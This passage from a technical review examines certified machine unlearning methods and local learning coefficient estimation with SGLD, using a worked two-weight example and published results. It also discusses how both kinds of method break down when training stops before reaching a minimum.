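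Developers have a reason to prefer the deleted-data update, which takes less computation. To remove 1,000 images from a training set of 50,000, they compute gradients for the 1,000 deleted images instead of the 49,000 that remain.

On the stopped two-weight run the two updates come apart. The table gives the value of b afterwards, first with nothing to delete and then after deleting the example from earlier sections whose loss is lowest at b = 2:

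| Final value of b | Nothing deleted | Example at b = 2 deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for the remaining data | 0 | −0.020 |
| Repeating the 1,000 steps | 0.905 | 0.904 |
| Retained-data update | 0 | −0.020 |
| Deleted-data update | 0.905 | 0.894 |

When there is no data to delete, the retained-data update still moves b by 0.905, which finishes the training. The deleted-data update leaves b unchanged, so the slope stays at 0.00905. Because this loss is quadratic, Guo and colleagues' bound r is zero, and a developer who applied it here would add no noise.

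Which update is better depends on what "retrained" means. If it means reaching the exact minimum for the remaining data, the retained-data update is right and the deleted-data update misses by about 0.91. If it means repeating the same 1,000 steps without the example, the retained-data update misses by 0.92 and the deleted-data update by 0.010. That smaller error is still ten times the error from leaving the model unchanged, though damping that matches the length of the run would remove nearly all of it.

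### Extending the step to deep networks

Guo and colleagues' proof fails for deep networks in two places. The loss can have negative curvature, and nothing limits how far the retrained weights lie from the original ones. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, deal with the first problem by adding damping λ larger than the highest curvature. For the second, they keep the length of the weight vector below a limit C throughout training. They then prove that the updated weights lie within a distance

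D = 2C(MC + λ) / (λ + h)

of the retrained ones, where h is the lowest curvature and M limits how fast the curvature changes. For a convex loss with curvature of at least K, the undamped step has a tighter bound of 2MC²/K. The noise added to each weight must have a standard deviation of at least (D/ε)√(2 ln(1.25/δ)). This formula is for ε below 1, and larger values need a correction.

They also adapt the proof to training that stopped early by adding terms for the gradients left in the original and retrained models. However, the proof replaces the method's deleted-data update with the retained-data update, a substitution that is valid only if the full gradient is zero. The bound therefore lacks a term for the damped Newton step. The omission hardly matters with damping this heavy. In the two-weight example, λ would have to exceed 100, and the missing step would be about 0.00009. For a series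 of deletions, Zhang and colleagues switch the method to the retained-data update because the model is no longer at a minimum after the first deletion.

In the experiments, they deleted 1,000 random images from the training data of three networks. The table shows accuracy on the deleted images, in per cent:

| Network and data | Original | Retrained | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, handwritten digits | 98.3 | 97.2 | 97.6 |
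| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 94.5 | 93.1 | 93.7 |

Unlearning was more than ten times as fast as retraining. On CIFAR-10, though, the unlearned network did almost as well on the deleted images as the original, while retraining lowered accuracy by five points. The averages cover only three runs and vary by about three points, so this is weak evidence either way. Mu and Klabjan later tested the same method on a network that had learned from photographs of celebrities. It lowered the score on the deleted people from 0.9956 to 0.9949, compared with 0.946 after retraining. (A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.)

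### How much the bound rules out

Any two weight vectors of length at most C are at most 2C apart. The bound D is smaller than 2C only if h is greater than MC, which requires strong positive curvature in every direction. If the curvature is negative in any direction, D is larger than 2C however much damping is used.

Zhang and colleagues' own measurements show the problem. They limited the CIFAR-10 network to C = 20, so no retrained model could have been more than 40 away:

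| Damping | Proved bound | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.51 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.18 |
| 100 | 78.5 | 26.17 |
| 1,000 | 47.0 | 26.17 |
| 10,000 | 43.8 | 26.17 |

Every bound is above 40. As damping grows, the update shrinks towards zero, so 26.17 must be roughly the distance between the original and retrained models before any unlearning. The update did not bring the original model closer to the retrained one. Most of that distance probably comes from the randomness of training.

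Even the best of these bounds requires noise with a standard deviation of 212 in every weight at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, although the weight vector has a length of at most 20. Zhang and colleagues instead chose noise small enough to preserve accuracy, 0.001 for this network, and calculated the certificate afterwards. They report ε between 100 and 5,000 and δ between 0.1 and 1. An outcome can be 10⁴³ times as likely after unlearning as after retraining when ε is 100, and any two models satisfy the definition when δ is 1.

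The paper also uses guesses for the constants, setting M to 1 and the lowest curvature to 0, because valid bounds are hard to find for a real network. It acknowledges that this makes the stated certificate imprecise.

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) describes a baseline that does better than such a bound. It shortens the weight vector to length C if it is longer, then adds enough noise to hide a distance of 2C. This doesn't require gradients, curvature or knowledge of the deleted data, and the weights don't have to be at a minimum.

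The numbers are far worse for a language model. Cai and colleagues found negative curvature throughout pretraining, so D would exceed 2C. The total noise also grows with the number of weights. In a model with seven billion weights, noise that hides a distance D at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 moves the model by about 400,000 times D. To keep that movement below 1% of C, a developer would need a bound 80 million times smaller than 2C.

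### How many steps a convex model needs

For convex models, the Newton approach is sounder. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that each further Newton step roughly squares the remaining error, so an error of 0.1 might become 0.01, then 0.0001, then 0.00000001. The steps are computed on the retained data, so they also remove error left by unfinished training, provided they start close enough to the minimum.

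That condition is harder to meet in flat directions. If the curvature is at least κ and changes by at most c per unit of distance, the start must lie within 2κ/c of the minimum. For b, with a curvature of 0.01 and c = 1, this limit is 0.02. The stopped run is 0.905 from the minimum, so it fails the condition.

The early proofs assume that the curvature of every example's loss lies between two fixed positive limits. This cannot hold when there are about as many weights as examples, even for penalised linear regression. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption for linear predictors of this size. They found that deleting even a single example while keeping predictions accurate takes two Newton steps instead of one.

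*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with Zou and colleagues' paper, reached the opposite conclusion, that one step is enough. It keeps the same step but changes the definition of a certificate. Zou and colleagues' definition requires δ = 0, and the noise they use to meet it has a typical length proportional to the number of weights. Pandey and colleagues measure how well a statistical test could tell the two models apart, which suits Gaussian noise. The typical length of that noise grows only with the square root of the number of weights, so the method can tolerate a larger leftover error. Both papers start from an exact minimum.

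*On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (Doikov and Koloskova, 2026) compares Newton steps with gradient steps for linear models, including logistic regression. With a squared weight penalty, the number of gradient steps is proportional to the ratio of the highest possible curvature to the penalty, while the number of Newton steps does not depend on that ratio. Higher accuracy requires only a few more steps.

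They also prove that deletion is easy if a model trained without the data would have predicted it well, because the minima with and without the data are then close together. Their proofs assume an exact minimum at the start for simplicity. Their method follows the gradient on the remaining data until the weights are provably close to the new minimum, so starting short of the original minimum should require extra steps but not invalidate the certificate.

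They also reduce the noise in steep directions, where it does the most harm, but the expected error still grows with the square root of the number of weights.

Real deletion requests can also be harder to handle than random ones. People from one country may all use a new privacy right, or a developer may remove everything on one topic. Guo and Cao found that Zhang and colleagues' method loses more accuracy relative to retraining when such deletions change the mix of data more. They propose several shorter Newton steps, each limited to a region where the quadratic approximation is reliable. The bound they prove in advance is the size of the starting gradient plus an allowance for each step, so it is never smaller than that size.

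### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues' main method makes no assumption about how the model was trained or about its loss. It first caps the length of the weight vector, then fine-tunes on the remaining data, limiting the size of each gradient and adding noise at every step. With their weights capped, the original and retrained models start within a known distance of each other, and the noise makes them progressively harder to tell apart. The certificate compares the two models after both have gone through this procedure.

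Spreading the noise over many steps does not reduce the total, but it lets the gradient steps in between repair some of the damage. With a weight vector of length at most 20, gradients of length at most 10, a step size of 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the baseline adds noise with a standard deviation of 194 to each weight in a single step. The simplest version of noisy fine-tuning adds noise with a standard deviation of 29 at each of 200 steps, which accumulates to about 410.

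Koloskova and colleagues tested their method by deleting a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a network with 20,000 weights, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Once the certificate was in place, they continued with ordinary training. The table shows how many epochs each method needed to reach a given accuracy:

| Target accuracy | Retraining | Noise added once | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
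| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

The settings of one plotted run cast doubt on the suggestion that the network recovers quickly because it keeps useful information from the original. A strong weight penalty halved the weights at each of 30 steps, which shrank the original weights' contribution to less than a billionth of its initial size. By then the accumulated noise had a length of about 41, while the gradient steps could contribute at most 0.2. If the run followed the stated formula, ordinary training restarted from a practically random network. Retraining from random weights of the same size would show whether the quick recovery depends on the original model at all.

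Unlearning only the top layers of a pretrained network gave a smaller gain. Noisy fine-tuning took 32 epochs to reach 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a harder image benchmark, while retraining took 34. Training with differential privacy never passed 20%, even with a much weaker certificate of ε = 50.

Koloskova and colleagues name the number of weights as a limitation because noise does more harm in models with more weights. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) proposes adding the noise to one part of the weight space at a time to reduce this harm.

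### Langevin dynamics and rewinding

*Langevin Unlearning* (2024) replaces the minimum with a distribution over the weights. The developer adds noise at every step of the original training, so the weights keep moving, but their distribution approaches a single stable one, even if the loss is not convex. To delete data, the developer continues the noisy training on the remaining examples, which moves the distribution towards the one that retraining would approach.

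This method requires a known limit on the curvature, and the developer must plan for unlearning before training begins. Mu and Klabjan quote the original paper's description of the method's bound for non-convex losses as "not tight enough to be applied in practice".

Mu and Klabjan's method returns to a checkpoint saved K steps before the end of a T-step training run, repeats the last K steps on the remaining data, and adds noise once. It best suits models whose training stopped early, because its certificate compares the result with T steps of retraining, whether or not those steps reach an optimum. If K equals T, the method is full retraining and needs no noise.

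For smaller K, the noise must hide the effect that the deleted data had before the checkpoint. Suppose the developer deletes m of N examples, no example's gradient is longer than G, and no curvature is larger than h in size. With a step size of η, the required noise is proportional to

(mG/hN) × [(1 + ηhN/(N − m))^(T−K) − 1] × (1 + ηh)^K

The formula allows for the worst case, in which negative curvature enlarges the difference at every step. In the two-weight example, h is 100 and the theorem permits a step size of 0.005, so the difference could grow 1.5-fold at each step. Rewinding 500 of 1,000 steps to delete one example in 100 would then require noise of more than 10¹⁷⁰. This loss has no negative curvature, so the actual difference in b would be less than 0.001.

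In their main comparison, Mu and Klabjan instead fixed the noise at 0.01 for every certified method. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify celebrities' faces as male or female, then deleted a few of the celebrities. Rewinding 74% of the run lowered the score on the deleted people from 0.999 to 0.900, while retraining lowered it to 0.946. Rewinding also lowered the score on new photographs of the remaining celebrities from 0.984 to 0.953, while retraining left it at 0.984. The method changed the model, but part of the change was damage from noise. They also trained on large batches and estimated G and h from samples, although the theorem requires using the full data set at every step and values of G and h that are true upper limits.

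### Which language models could have a certificate

No one appears to have published a meaningful certificate for deleting pretraining data from a large language model. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an exact unlearning method that splits the training data into parts, so that the developer needs to retrain only what depended on the deleted part. The survey describes the method's overhead as prohibitive for large language models.

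The proofs for noisy fine-tuning and training with differential privacy do not require the loss to be convex or the model to be at a minimum, so they could in principle cover a language model. However, the noise these methods add degrades the model's performance. A certificate from differential privacy also weakens as deletions accumulate. If training gives ε = 1 for one document, the guarantee for 1,000 documents is ε = 1,000.

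A certificate is more realistic if the deleted data affected only a small part of the model. Koloskova and colleagues unlearned only the top layers of a pretrained network, but could certify the whole network because the other layers were trained on public data and never changed. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops a certificate for models with fixed representations and a linear top layer trained with squared error and a penalty. A developer could use it for a classifier built on a language model's activations. The classifier's loss is quadratic, so one step computed on the retained data reaches the exact minimum wherever training stopped. But if the language model was also trained on the deleted data, the certificate does not cover what it learned from that data.

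Zhao and colleagues' method also checks the actual stored weights before release, because proofs apply to exact numbers and software rounds them.

Most unlearning research on language models aims instead to remove a topic or a dangerous ability, often by changing internal representations. Koloskova and colleagues note that such methods give no formal guarantee of data removal. Even a certificate would not show that a dangerous ability is gone, because it covers only the examples on the deletion list. If other documents teach the same skill, a model retrained without those examples would still have it, and a certified model could too.

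Without a certificate, apparent forgetting can be shallow. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, removed one class of images from a classifier in several ways, then tried to recover the lost ability with small changes to the weights. The results differed clearly from those for a retrained model when the unlearning used influence functions or training to raise the loss on the deleted images. They were closer to the retrained model's when it used ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining data. *SoK* also proves a limit on how much ability such small changes can restore. The limit carries over to certified models but weakens as ε and δ grow, so certificates as loose as those for deep networks would add little protection.

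## The local learning coefficient

Curvature describes a minimum poorly when many settings of the weights produce the same model, as with scale-invariant weights and the two matrices of a LoRA adapter. The Hessian then has zero curvature in some directions, whether the loss stays constant there or rises slowly at first, as b⁴ does. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, extends statistical learning theory to models with this redundancy. It measures complexity by the volume of weight space where the loss is close to its minimum.

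### Volume near a minimum

Start at a local minimum w*, allow the loss to rise by at most ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights that qualify. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The whole number m adds a slowly changing factor, which disappears when m is 1.

In the two-weight example, the qualifying weights fill an ellipse of area 2πε, so λ is 1. Any minimum with positive curvature in all d directions has λ = d/2. Making the loss flatter along b enlarges the ellipse but does not change λ unless the curvature reaches zero. If the loss did not depend on b, the ellipse would become a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ would be ½. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) gives the example of a²b⁴, whose Hessian at the origin is zero and whose LLC is ¼.

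A lower LLC means more redundancy. Each time a small loss tolerance ε is halved, specifying weights that meet it takes about λ more bits, where λ is the LLC. Unlike the determinant of the Hessian, the LLC does not depend on the coordinates used for the weights.

Interpretability researchers estimate the LLC at many checkpoints during training. A rise suggests the model has begun to use more of its weights, which may mark a new stage of training even if the loss curve looks smooth. Hoogland and colleagues used LLC curves to identify stages in transformer development. George Wang and colleagues restricted the estimate to the weights of single attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, and used it to follow how heads specialise.

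### The estimator

Nobody can compute the volume directly in a large network. Lau and colleagues proposed a sampling method in 2023:

estimated λ = nβ × [average of L(w) over samples − L(w*)]

The samples come from a distribution proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²)

Here n is the number of training examples, and β is an inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the sampler prefers a low loss. The constant γ pulls the samples towards the starting weights. The usual sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), repeats the update

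w ← w − (s/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + random noise of variance s

with the gradient taken on a random batch. It is gradient descent with a pull and added noise.

The formula works because the curvature cancels. Without the pull, the samples spread along a direction of curvature h with variance 1/(nβh), which raises the average loss by ½h × 1/(nβh), or 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives ½ for every direction, however steep, and d/2 in total for d directions. The pull lowers each direction's contribution to ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ). With nβ = 10,000 and γ = 100, the steep weight a contributes 0.50 and the flat weight b contributes 0.25. The estimate at the minimum is therefore 0.75, while the true LLC is 1.

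**The derivation uses the assumption of a minimum in its last term, where L(w*) stands for the lowest loss in the neighbourhood.**

### Running downhill

If the starting weights lie on a slope, the sampler moves downhill until the pull balances the slope. The average loss can then be lower than the loss at the start, which makes the estimate negative. For a direction with slope g and curvature h, the estimate is

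½ · nβh/(nβh + γ) − (nβg)²(nβh + 2γ) / [2(nβh + γ)²]

The first part is the value at a minimum, and the second is the error from the slope. On the stopped run, the samples centre on b = 0.452 instead of 0.905, and the estimate is about −30. A stronger pull reduces the error, but it also hides the flat direction:

| Pull γ | Estimate at the minimum | Estimate at the stopped weights |
|---|---|---|
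| 1 | 1.00 | −39.9 |
| 100 | 0.75 | −30.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

In the last row the two estimates are nearly equal, but b contributes almost nothing to either, and the pull has also halved a's share.

Cai (2026) derives the same effect in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* for a loss with a slope and no curvature, where the estimate is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. Cai writes that the number away from a minimum is "a finite-scale response rather than an LLC estimate".

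An alternative estimator does not use L(w*). It multiplies the variance of the loss across samples by (nβ)², and Imai proved in 2019 that this also converges to the learning coefficient under suitable conditions. A slope distorts this estimate in the opposite direction, raising it, because samples spread along a slope have widely varying losses. In the two-weight example with γ = 100, the estimate is 0.63 at the minimum and 10.9 at the stopped weights. Calculating both estimates from the same samples would therefore be a way to detect a slope with little extra computation.

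Random batches cause a further problem for the variance method because their noise adds to the measured variance of the loss. Cai estimates this noise by evaluating the same weights on several batches, then subtracts it. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40. The corrected measure fell in mid-training and then rose in all five runs, while the uncorrected one kept falling from epoch 40 to epoch 100. Cai presents the corrected measure as a diagnostic of training and does not claim it equals the LLC at these checkpoints.

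### Negative estimates in a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reported negative LLC estimates in a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and training tends to pause at settings where some of the arrows form a regular polygon. As the loss dropped from one plateau to the next, the estimated LLC rose.

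The highest-loss plateaus had negative estimates. Chen and colleagues traced these to the sampler's step size, which let some chains of samples jump to a different configuration with a lower loss. An initial slope was not the cause, because the polygons at these plateaus are stationary points. The researchers had used the same settings throughout because they could not predict which polygons a run would visit.

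In a separate test, they tuned the step size for groups of similar polygons, using steps up to 100 times smaller for those with the highest loss. They also discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. None of the resulting estimates was negative. For the pentagon and the hexagon, whose exact LLCs are 7 and 8.5, the estimates were 7.7 and 9.0.

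The filter makes sense at a known stationary point, where a chain that finds a much lower loss has left the region of interest. At an ordinary checkpoint, it could hide the problem. In the stopped two-weight run, the loss almost never rises back to its starting value once the sampler has settled, so the filter would discard every chain that had worked properly.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

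Deep linear networks multiply their input by several weight matrices in succession, with no nonlinear function between them. They can compute only what a single matrix can, but many combinations of matrices have the same product, so many different weights reach the same minimum loss. Aoyagi derived an exact formula for their learning coefficient, which makes them the largest networks on which anyone can check the estimator against the true value.

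Furman and Lau generated random networks of this kind with up to 100 million weights and found that the estimates were close to the theoretical values. This was also true when they first trained the networks with gradient descent instead of starting at a known solution. They ran the sampler for 10,000 to 50,000 steps and kept only the last 10%, because stopping before the loss levels off makes the estimate too low.

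Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best settings of the weights, but a particular setting can have a higher one. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) removed this ambiguity by constructing settings whose own LLC is known exactly, and compared five samplers. Each had an average error near zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Versions of SGLD that adapt the step size to each weight, as Adam does, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked pairs of networks correctly by LLC.

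The errors also depended on the quantity being measured. Plain SGLD underestimated it at the most redundant settings but was accurate at typical settings, where the adaptive versions overestimated it. Such a bias could exaggerate or hide a drop in a model's redundancy during training.

No theory explains why the sampler works as well as it does. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the standard convergence guarantees rest on conditions that fail for deep linear networks with more than one layer. Their benchmark also starts every chain at an exact minimum, so good results on it don't show that the sampler works at checkpoints where the loss still has a slope.

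### Ranking checkpoints of a transformer

Researchers who use the LLC on transformers usually reply that they don't need its true value. They keep the sampler's settings fixed during a run and look only at whether the estimate rises or falls. Chen and colleagues make this argument for their negative estimates, which they report are in the correct order.

The error from a slope changes as the slope does, so it can change the ranking, which a constant error would not. As the two-weight run continues, the estimate rises from −30 after 1,000 steps to −4.3 after 10,000 and 0.75 after 100,000, only because the slope is shrinking. Someone reading this curve would conclude that the model was becoming more complex, although the loss has the same shape throughout and its LLC is always 1.

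The most extensive test on language models compares the estimated LLC with compressibility. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, argue that a model with a higher LLC has less room around its minimum, so rounding its weights requires a finer grid. They tested this on checkpoints of the open Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each checkpoint, they found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over long stretches of training, the number of grid values needed rose linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit).

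This is weaker support than it appears from the R², because the fits leave out some checkpoints and both quantities rise with training time in most of the models. Any other measure that grew smoothly during training would also correlate with compressibility. A harder test would be to compare models that trained for the same length of time but differed in redundancy.

Other ways of damaging the models gave less clear results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the limit on compression largely followed the LLC, but for the 6.9-billion-weight model the limit levelled off late in training. Adding random noise of a fixed size gave a more complicated relation, and removing attention heads gave results too irregular to compare.

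Their settings, nβ = 30 and γ = 300, protect the estimate from slopes. Under the quadratic model, a gradient of norm 1 lowers the estimate by at most 3, provided no curvature is negative. Their estimates were in the hundreds, so a slope could distort the curve much only if the gradient norm were several times larger than 1.

The protection makes the estimate less sensitive. With these settings, a direction needs a curvature of 10 to contribute half of its full share of ½. A direction as flat as b would contribute 0.0005. This may partly explain why the estimates, which Urdshals and colleagues themselves call unrealistic, are so low for models with up to billions of weights. They also ran each chain for only 100 or 200 steps, far fewer than in the tests on deep linear networks.

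Short chains can change what the estimate measures. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) estimates the LLC of single heads, layers and whole models during training. Each chain has 160 to 210 updates, and the average includes the early ones. With the paper's step sizes and the standard SGLD update, the pull toward the trained weights would undo at most about 0.005% of any displacement over a whole chain. The chain would have time to settle only in directions with curvatures in the hundreds or more.

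In all other directions, the samples spread out randomly by the same amount, so the rise in loss is proportional to the sum of the curvatures, a property of the Hessian. A curve of these estimates may still show when a component changes, but the theory of redundancy no longer explains their values.

Restricting the estimate to a small part of a model can also fail outright. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), the estimate for one block of a small network was 147, with an uncertainty of 2. For a single dead unit, meaning one that no longer affects the output, the estimate was below zero, and no sampler setting corrected it. This error was easy to spot because the true LLC is never negative, but an estimate of 100 that should have been 130 would be hard to spot.

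Changing the data removes the slope. When Furman and Lau tracked deep linear networks during training, they replaced the correct answers with each checkpoint's own outputs, which puts every checkpoint at a minimum of the new loss, as in the proximal Bregman response function. On the stopped two-weight run, this replacement restores the estimate of 0.75. In Furman and Lau's experiments, the estimate rose each time the network moved to a new plateau of the original loss.

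The relabelled version measures how many nearby weights give the same outputs as the checkpoint, whether or not those outputs are correct. This is arguably the better quantity for studying a model's internal structure. For a language model, the model's own predicted probabilities could similarly replace the actual next token as the label.

### Bayesian influence functions

The same sampler can also estimate the influence of training examples. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse Hessian with a covariance. They draw weights near the trained model, record the loss on a training example and on a test question for each draw, and calculate

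influence = −covariance(loss on the training example, loss on the test question)

If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving the training example more weight should lower the loss on the test question. The method needs no matrix inverse, so directions of zero curvature don't cause problems. Kreer and colleagues show that its leading term is the damped influence function, with the pull acting as the damping. They add that the definition "is not restricted to local minima".

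That is true of the definition, because a covariance exists wherever the sampler starts. But on a slope the samples describe a region further downhill. If the loss is quadratic, the covariance equals the influence function of the loss plus the pull, taken at the minimum of that sum. It therefore estimates an example's effect on further training from the checkpoint, with a penalty on distance. The table applies the method to the two training examples from the earlier sections, with nβ = 10,000:

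| Change in b after removing the example | Example at b = 2 | Example at b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two minima | −0.0202 | −0.0051 |
| Repeating the 1,000 steps | −0.0010 | +0.0004 |
| Covariance at the minimum, γ = 100 | −0.0100 | −0.0025 |
| Covariance at the stopped weights, γ = 100 | −0.0077 | −0.0002 |
| Covariance at the stopped weights, γ = 951 | −0.0011 | +0.0003 |

With γ = 100, the samples have moved past 0.5, so the method gives the wrong sign for the second example's effect on the actual run. The larger γ, which corresponds to the weight penalty that reproduces early stopping, keeps the samples near b = 0.82, and both results come close to those from repeating the run. Bayesian influence functions therefore don't formally require a minimum, but the user must choose γ to match the question, much as with damping.

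Kreer and colleagues tested the method by retraining ResNet-9 image classifiers on random subsets of the data. The method predicted the retraining results about as well as EKFAC, and slightly better when the data sets were small. On a fine-tuned language model with 14 million weights it did worse than EKFAC, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling. They do not appear to have compared models stopped before convergence with converged ones.

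The method's main practical advantage is its speed in answering a few questions about a large model. For 18 test questions and 400 training passages, it was about 100 times as fast as EKFAC on the largest Pythia models tested. On the small image classifiers, EKFAC was about five times as fast as this method. The method also gives the influence of every token on every other token in a single set of runs. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, the strongest links included those between translations, such as "She" and "elle".

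*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses the same covariances to detect anomalous behaviour, and describes the covariance calculated from SGLD samples as an unbiased estimate. The estimate is unbiased only if the samples follow the intended distribution, which nobody has proved for networks with redundant weights.
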